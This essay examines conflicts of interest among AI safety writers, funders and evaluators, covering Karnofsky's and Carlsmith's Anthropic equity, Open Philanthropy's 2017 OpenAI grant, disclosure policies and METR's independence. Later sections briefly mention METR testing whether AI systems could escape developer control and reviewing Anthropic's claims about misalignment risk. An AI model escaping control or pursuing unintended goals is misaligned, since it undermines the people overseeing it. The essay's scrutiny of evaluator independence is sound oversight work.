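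One objection is that warnings of danger can be good for business, because a company that calls its product powerful enough to threaten humanity is also advertising the product's power. In the 2025 discussion of Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, one commenter said that many people already dismiss the companies' warnings on these grounds, and that outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest. If an author has reason to warn about safe and dangerous companies alike, readers learn little from the warnings. If the author criticised 60% of the bad companies in the example and 50% of the good ones, a reader who saw a company criticised should raise the probability that it was bad from 50% to only about 55%.

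It therefore helps to ask how much a proposal would hurt the author's company compared with its rivals. A general warning about superintelligence does Anthropic very little harm. Safety rules modelled on Anthropic's existing policies could even help it, since competitors would have more to change. Support for a pause is harder to explain as self-interest. A pause might protect the leading companies from newcomers, but Anthropic's value of more than $1 trillion depends heavily on future growth, and a long pause would probably reduce it. Karnofsky's support for a pause is therefore better evidence of his sincerity than his support for safety standards is.

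Arguing for a pause costs an author whose household owns part of an AI lab very little. Suppose an essay raises the chance of a pause by one in a million, and a pause would halve the value of a $20 billion holding. The household's expected loss is $10,000, or one two-millionth of its stake. The essay is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than the size of the holding suggests. Deliberate distortion is also less likely, because an essay slanted against a pause would gain the household equally little. If the stake biases a writer like Karnofsky, it is probably because he has wanted the company to succeed for years, and he may not notice the bias.

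### Whether to give up the shares

Since readers discount so unreliably, it might be better to remove the stake. Karnofsky gave three reasons in 2024 why his wife had no immediate plan to divest fully:

- The decision was hers. Even so, his conflict stays as large as before.
- Her shares carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of them could affect how Anthropic was run. This reason looks weaker now that her brother Dario still votes the shares he has given away.
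- Full divestment would make little difference to his real or perceived conflict, because he would still be married to the company's president. He is right that he could never claim to be impartial. But losing a multibillion-dollar stake would remove a large part of the conflict, even if critics went on distrusting him.

Karnofsky concluded that his conflict of interest would remain and that people would have to weigh it for themselves while judging his arguments on their merits. He added that his new job at the Carnegie Endowment gave him no authority over grants. The commenter who had raised the issue thought influencing national policy was, if anything, more alarming than influencing grants.

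Karnofsky's answer works well for arguments that readers can check. If he argues that a rule would be hard to enforce, they can examine his reasoning regardless of his marriage. It works less well when he asks them to trust his judgement of people or events they can't see. An assurance that Anthropic's leaders would put safety before profit is much less credible from someone with billions of dollars at stake, and disclosure alone can't restore that credibility.

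Carlsmith, unlike Karnofsky, could still turn down his shares when he announced his move to Anthropic in November 2025. In his post, he acknowledged that equity could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt Anthropic commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares fall, but accepted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. He also thought Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the AI race on its own, which could cost its shareholders enormous sums.

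A commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. The commenter argued that someone who would help evaluate Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune by finding that further training or deployment was unsafe.

Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real and that refusing equity would remove much of it, though a salary could also make him reluctant to cause trouble. But he didn't want to turn down that much money casually. He could give some of it away, and he also valued the freedom to change careers, fund his own projects, help his family and perhaps raise children. He was unsure what the general rule should be, but thought it might work to pay safety staff the same total amount entirely in cash. Expecting them to give up equity without replacing it would mean a large pay cut and could push good researchers towards jobs making AI more capable. He provisionally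 planned to accept the shares, keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and give up the shares later if he changed his mind.

An Anthropic employee with equity in the company joined the discussion and doubted that his shares affected his decisions much. He had legally pledged half of them to charity, and said he never noticed their value influencing him when he argued internally for commercially costly measures. He thought friends and colleagues were a far larger source of bias. He suggested that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably influences someone's views on AI at least ten times as much as owning shares.

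Several people disagreed with him. One replied that failing to notice an influence is poor evidence that it isn't there, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. The peer reviewers who wrongly believed they could correct for conflicts are another reason for caution. Another commenter thought that if social pressure was the larger problem, Carlsmith should refuse the equity and also plan how to resist the pressure. The person who had first raised the question argued that even honourable people rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about AI risk usually is.

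Some people thought that owning shares in the company could make an employee's warnings more credible. Colleagues may find an argument for a costly safety measure more persuasive when the person making it also stands to lose money. The commenter who made this point still thought it was better to have no financial conflict when addressing outside audiences.

The employee may well be right that friends and colleagues matter more than shares, though nobody in the discussion had measured either effect. But people can refuse shares much more easily than they can replace their friends, so the comparison is a weak reason for keeping the shares. A clear disclosure is probably enough for Carlsmith's essays, because readers can test his arguments and he is free to write about AI without Anthropic's approval unless the subject is his own work there. The case for refusing equity is stronger for his work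 on Claude, where outsiders see much less of the reasoning.

Carlsmith doesn't appear to have announced since then that he has changed his mind. Many technology companies let employees keep their first shares only after a year. If Anthropic gave him those terms, his first shares vested in November 2026, the month the company went public.

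## Whether disclosure is enough for grantmakers and evaluators

Readers who distrust an essay can discount its claims or look for another view, but they have no similar remedy for a grant. Once a foundation has paid out $30 million, outsiders can't take any of it back if they learn that the person who approved it had a conflict of interest, and applicants who lost out may never learn of the tie. Evaluations are also hard to correct. Evaluators often work with confidential documents and unreleased models, so outsiders can't repeat their tests. A mistaken finding that a model is safe may also affect people who never read the report.

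Publicly disclosing a tie achieves less in grantmaking and evaluation than in a blog post. Someone has to act on the conflict before the grant is paid or the evaluation is published.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money, and acknowledged that the grant was much larger than its others on AI risk.

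The public write-up ended with a section called "Relationship disclosures". It reported that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This is a very good disclosure because it names the people and makes clear that the ties went beyond routine professional contact.

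But Open Philanthropy's write-up mentions no recusal or independent review of the decision. Recusing Karnofsky might not have been enough, because the ties may also have affected the advice behind the grant. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best met its criteria, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. The write-up doesn't specify whether they advised on this grant, but if they did, Karnofsky's colleagues would still have been relying partly on OpenAI employees to judge whether OpenAI deserved the money.

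The board seat added another conflict. Directors owe loyalty to the organisation they govern, while a grantmaker has to be willing to stop funding it. Open Philanthropy planned to base renewal partly on whether its involvement was making OpenAI a more positive force for safety. Karnofsky would have had an interest in the answer, since much of that involvement was his own. His tie to OpenAI later became financial as well, when Daniela Amodei worked there and received equity.

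None of this shows that the grant was a mistake. Open Philanthropy argued that OpenAI could become extraordinarily important if advanced AI came sooner than expected, which was a good prediction. It also thought the existing friendships would help the two organisations communicate. Still, outsiders can't tell whether a funder without these ties would have paid less or demanded more in return.

### Publishing ties or keeping them internal

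Five months later, in August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that its views had changed on what information was important to share, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy kept a few disclosures, including the OpenAI one, that people had already discussed publicly or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant.

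Grant investigators, the staff who research and recommend grants, still had to disclose their ties internally to the people approving the grant. Open Philanthropy also defended funding people its staff knew, arguing that it would lose some of its best opportunities if it ruled out every such grant.

Critics replied that if a tie like Karnofsky's arose again, the public might never hear of it. They also objected that the policy, unlike those of some other foundations, didn't automatically remove people with conflicts from a decision. Others thought it unfair to discuss named employees' relationships in public without their consent.

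The privacy argument is strong for a junior employee who is dating someone at a small charity, but much weaker for an executive director whose fiancée's brother works at the organisation receiving $30 million. For the junior employee, a grantmaker could publish the kind of tie and the remedy without naming anyone: "The investigator has a close friend at this organisation, so a second investigator reviewed the grant."

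GiveWell, Karnofsky's earlier organisation, still publishes names. Its *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated May 2025) covers ties as minor as a former employee renting an apartment from a grantee's board member. Many entries also record who stayed out of which decision. For example, Daniela Amodei sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell funds two charities whose chief executives are trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. She recuses herself from any board decision about these executives or their organisations.

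The page also lets critics question specific decisions. In late 2019 GiveWell hired Neil Buddy Shah, the head of the research organisation IDinsight, as its managing director. Before he started, GiveWell gave IDinsight $150,000, and Shah, who still worked there, gave input that shaped the decision. The sum was small and the grant supported work on COVID-19, but a reader could reasonably ask why he was involved. Under Open Philanthropy's policy, the public probably wouldn't have learned of his involvement.

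### How the internal procedure works

Open Philanthropy published a summary of its internal conflict policy, which in 2025 worked as follows:

1. Each grant investigator kept a list of ties that overlapped with their area of grantmaking. It covered family, romantic partners, close friends, sources of financial support, former employers, and mentors or mentees. They updated it at least once a year.
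2. The legal team reviewed the list with the organisation's leaders.
3. The lawyers drew up a "material conflicts" list of the ties that required action.
4. The investigator then had to take the required steps. The mildest was telling the people who approved the grant. A stronger one was having an independent reviewer assess it, and the strongest was full recusal. The choice depended on how strong the tie was, whether another reviewer was available, and how great the real or apparent risk of bias was.
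5. At the start of every investigation or renewal, the investigator made sure that managers and approvers knew about the conflict and the required steps.

A separate rule barred staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, and from trading any shares on confidential information. It exempted index funds. Staff who had bought shares in a company before it went on the list could apparently keep them, and might even have been unable to sell.

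The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, keeps most of this procedure. It no longer mentions a "material conflicts" list, and it says the legal team recommends remedies, though these can still include compulsory recusal. It also drops a list of examples, including an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee.

The main addition to Coefficient Giving's policy generally discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially at grantees, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with a grantmaker's job. It suggests attending as an observer instead. The policy would discourage the kind of board seat Karnofsky took at OpenAI in 2017.

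The procedure seems sensible, but outsiders can't see how well it works. Coefficient Giving could publish how many conflicts its lawyers reviewed each year and how many led to recusal, without identifying anyone.

Recusal also works best when a conflict affects only a few grants. By 2024, a grant to almost any group working on AI policy or safety testing could affect Anthropic, and so Karnofsky's family. He left Open Philanthropy's staff that April, partly to clarify his role in its funding decisions. This was a cleaner remedy than recusing himself repeatedly, but he left about three years after Anthropic was founded.

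### When the funder owns part of the company

An employee's recusal cannot remove a conflict that comes from the funder's own money. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and was once a non-voting observer on its board. A spokesman for him and Tuna declined to tell the *New York Times* which nonprofit received their stake in early 2025. The newspaper reported the stake's value only as "billions of dollars" in an article of 19 November 2026, which Jacobine (2026) shared on LessWrong in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

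Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), gave more specific figures in September. He claimed that the Good Ventures Foundation held the shares, that they made up most of its portfolio, and that their value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later.

The growth Bass describes is plausible. A $500 million stake at Anthropic's early 2025 valuation of $60 billion would have been about 0.8% of the company. At the $1.1 trillion value of its stock market offering, the same percentage would be worth about $9 billion, or somewhat less after dilution. But this doesn't establish Bass's claims that Good Ventures owns the shares and that they dominate its assets. Someone would need to check Good Ventures' annual tax returns to verify both.

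If he is right, the transfer removed the couple's personal profit but left their charitable work financially exposed. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $6 billion in one AI company's shares. If those shares halve in value, the foundation loses 30% of its assets and will probably have to make smaller grants. Every grantmaker who depends on its money has some reason to care about the share price, so no unaffected colleague can take over a decision about that company's critics.

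Open Philanthropy's grantmakers knew about Moskovitz's stake and could understand what it might mean for future budgets. This weakens the defence that they had no conflict because he made the investment himself, separately from Open Philanthropy.

Moskovitz told the *Times* that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." An investor protecting the share price wouldn't talk like that, which counts against the idea that he funds AI safety groups to help Anthropic. But he still has a conflict of interest. Selling the shares and spreading the proceeds across many companies would remove it, and other donors could meanwhile pay for evaluations of Anthropic.

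### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Many of those other donors may work at Anthropic. In March 2026, the AI news site Transformer estimated in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that the co-founders' pledges alone were worth $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic's value has roughly tripled since then. Transformer disclosed in the article that Coefficient Giving was its main funder.

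Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as updated in February 2026, recommends that outside bodies review AI companies' safety claims and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky, who led work on the update, pointed out on LessWrong that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

If these donors gave to groups whose views they share, without pressuring anyone, those groups would grow faster than the ones that want Anthropic to stop building larger models. Over time, the field would become friendlier to Anthropic even if no researcher changed their conclusions.

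The evaluator Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from donations by Anthropic employees and another 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce won't let funders control its findings. It also recuses staff with a significant financial interest in the company under evaluation, directly or through a spouse. But recusal can't remove the conflict that the donations create, because losing a third of the revenue would affect everyone who works there.

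Transluce deserves credit for publishing the percentages. Transformer found that several other AI safety nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, had no published conflict policy on donations from the companies' employees. A cap on total donations from any one company's staff would be better still, because it would limit the dependence that Transluce currently only discloses.

### Whether METR is independent enough

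METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could escape their developers' control. Its independence became more important in September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators such as METR inside AI companies, an arrangement he compared to bank supervision. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. It also wrote that evaluators shouldn't own equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

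Soon after Amodei's proposal, Gyges (2026) flatly answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR would probably fail the independence test for an accountant auditing a company's books, had too few staff (about 35 in total), and would have no power that Anthropic couldn't take away.

The financial part of this case is fairly weak. METR takes no money from AI companies and now refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In an earlier fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its founder, Beth Barnes, was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding.

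METR accepts large amounts of free model use from AI companies. Gyges considers this equivalent to payment, since the companies sell the same thing to customers. Evaluators have to use the models they test, but free use for METR's other research is a benefit that a company could withdraw.

Gyges also traced $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at RAND, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected that Coefficient Giving had always meant the money for METR, but admitted having no proof. Even if Gyges is right, METR's link to Anthropic's share price would run through RAND, Coefficient Giving and whichever nonprofit owns Moskovitz's former stake. Bass was wrong to conclude from ties like these that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

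The personal ties are more troubling. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges points out that an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally be disqualified for a conflict of interest.

One such tie involves Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR answered that he joined after the investigation ended. That helps, but it leaves open whether he was already discussing the board seat while his wife was investigating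 the company.

Job offers can create a similar problem. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that one evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR was still able to answer "No" on a standard checklist that asks whether evaluators currently work for the company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, wrote the checklist. Under a stricter rule for US accountants, an auditor who begins job talks with a client must leave the audit.

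Part of METR's defence is that it never claimed to be an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, describes its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and denies that METR was providing meaningful oversight. That defence was fair when METR's work was mainly research, but it is less persuasive now that Anthropic presents METR as a way to verify the company's commitments.

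METR's published work is better evidence in its favour. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their developers didn't intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They tentatively agreed, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

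Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the company's July models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published this then.

In both reviews, METR still agreed that the overall risk was low. Its criticisms deserve close to full weight because personal ties would have made them harder to write, but readers have more reason to discount this reassuring conclusion.

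Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review but didn't do so, and Jurkovic and colleagues reported that they changed no conclusions after its feedback. But the public would probably never see a review that a company had blocked, so one published review can't show how Anthropic would treat a damaging one. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, according to Dmytro Sizov (2026) of the Ukrainian site InternetUA. It can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

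Replacing METR with a commercial firm would reduce the social ties but bring back the financial one. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Apollo Research, another evaluator, also generally asks AI companies to pay for its work. It refuses fees that depend on the result and recuses staff with a financial interest in the company.

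A second evaluator is useful only if it is independent of the first. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) notes that a METR board member and former chief operating officer was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Agreement between METR and Transluce is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Pooled funding would take time to arrange, but METR could reduce its personal conflicts now. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. It could also adopt the accountants' rule on job talks, which would have removed one person from the November assessment.
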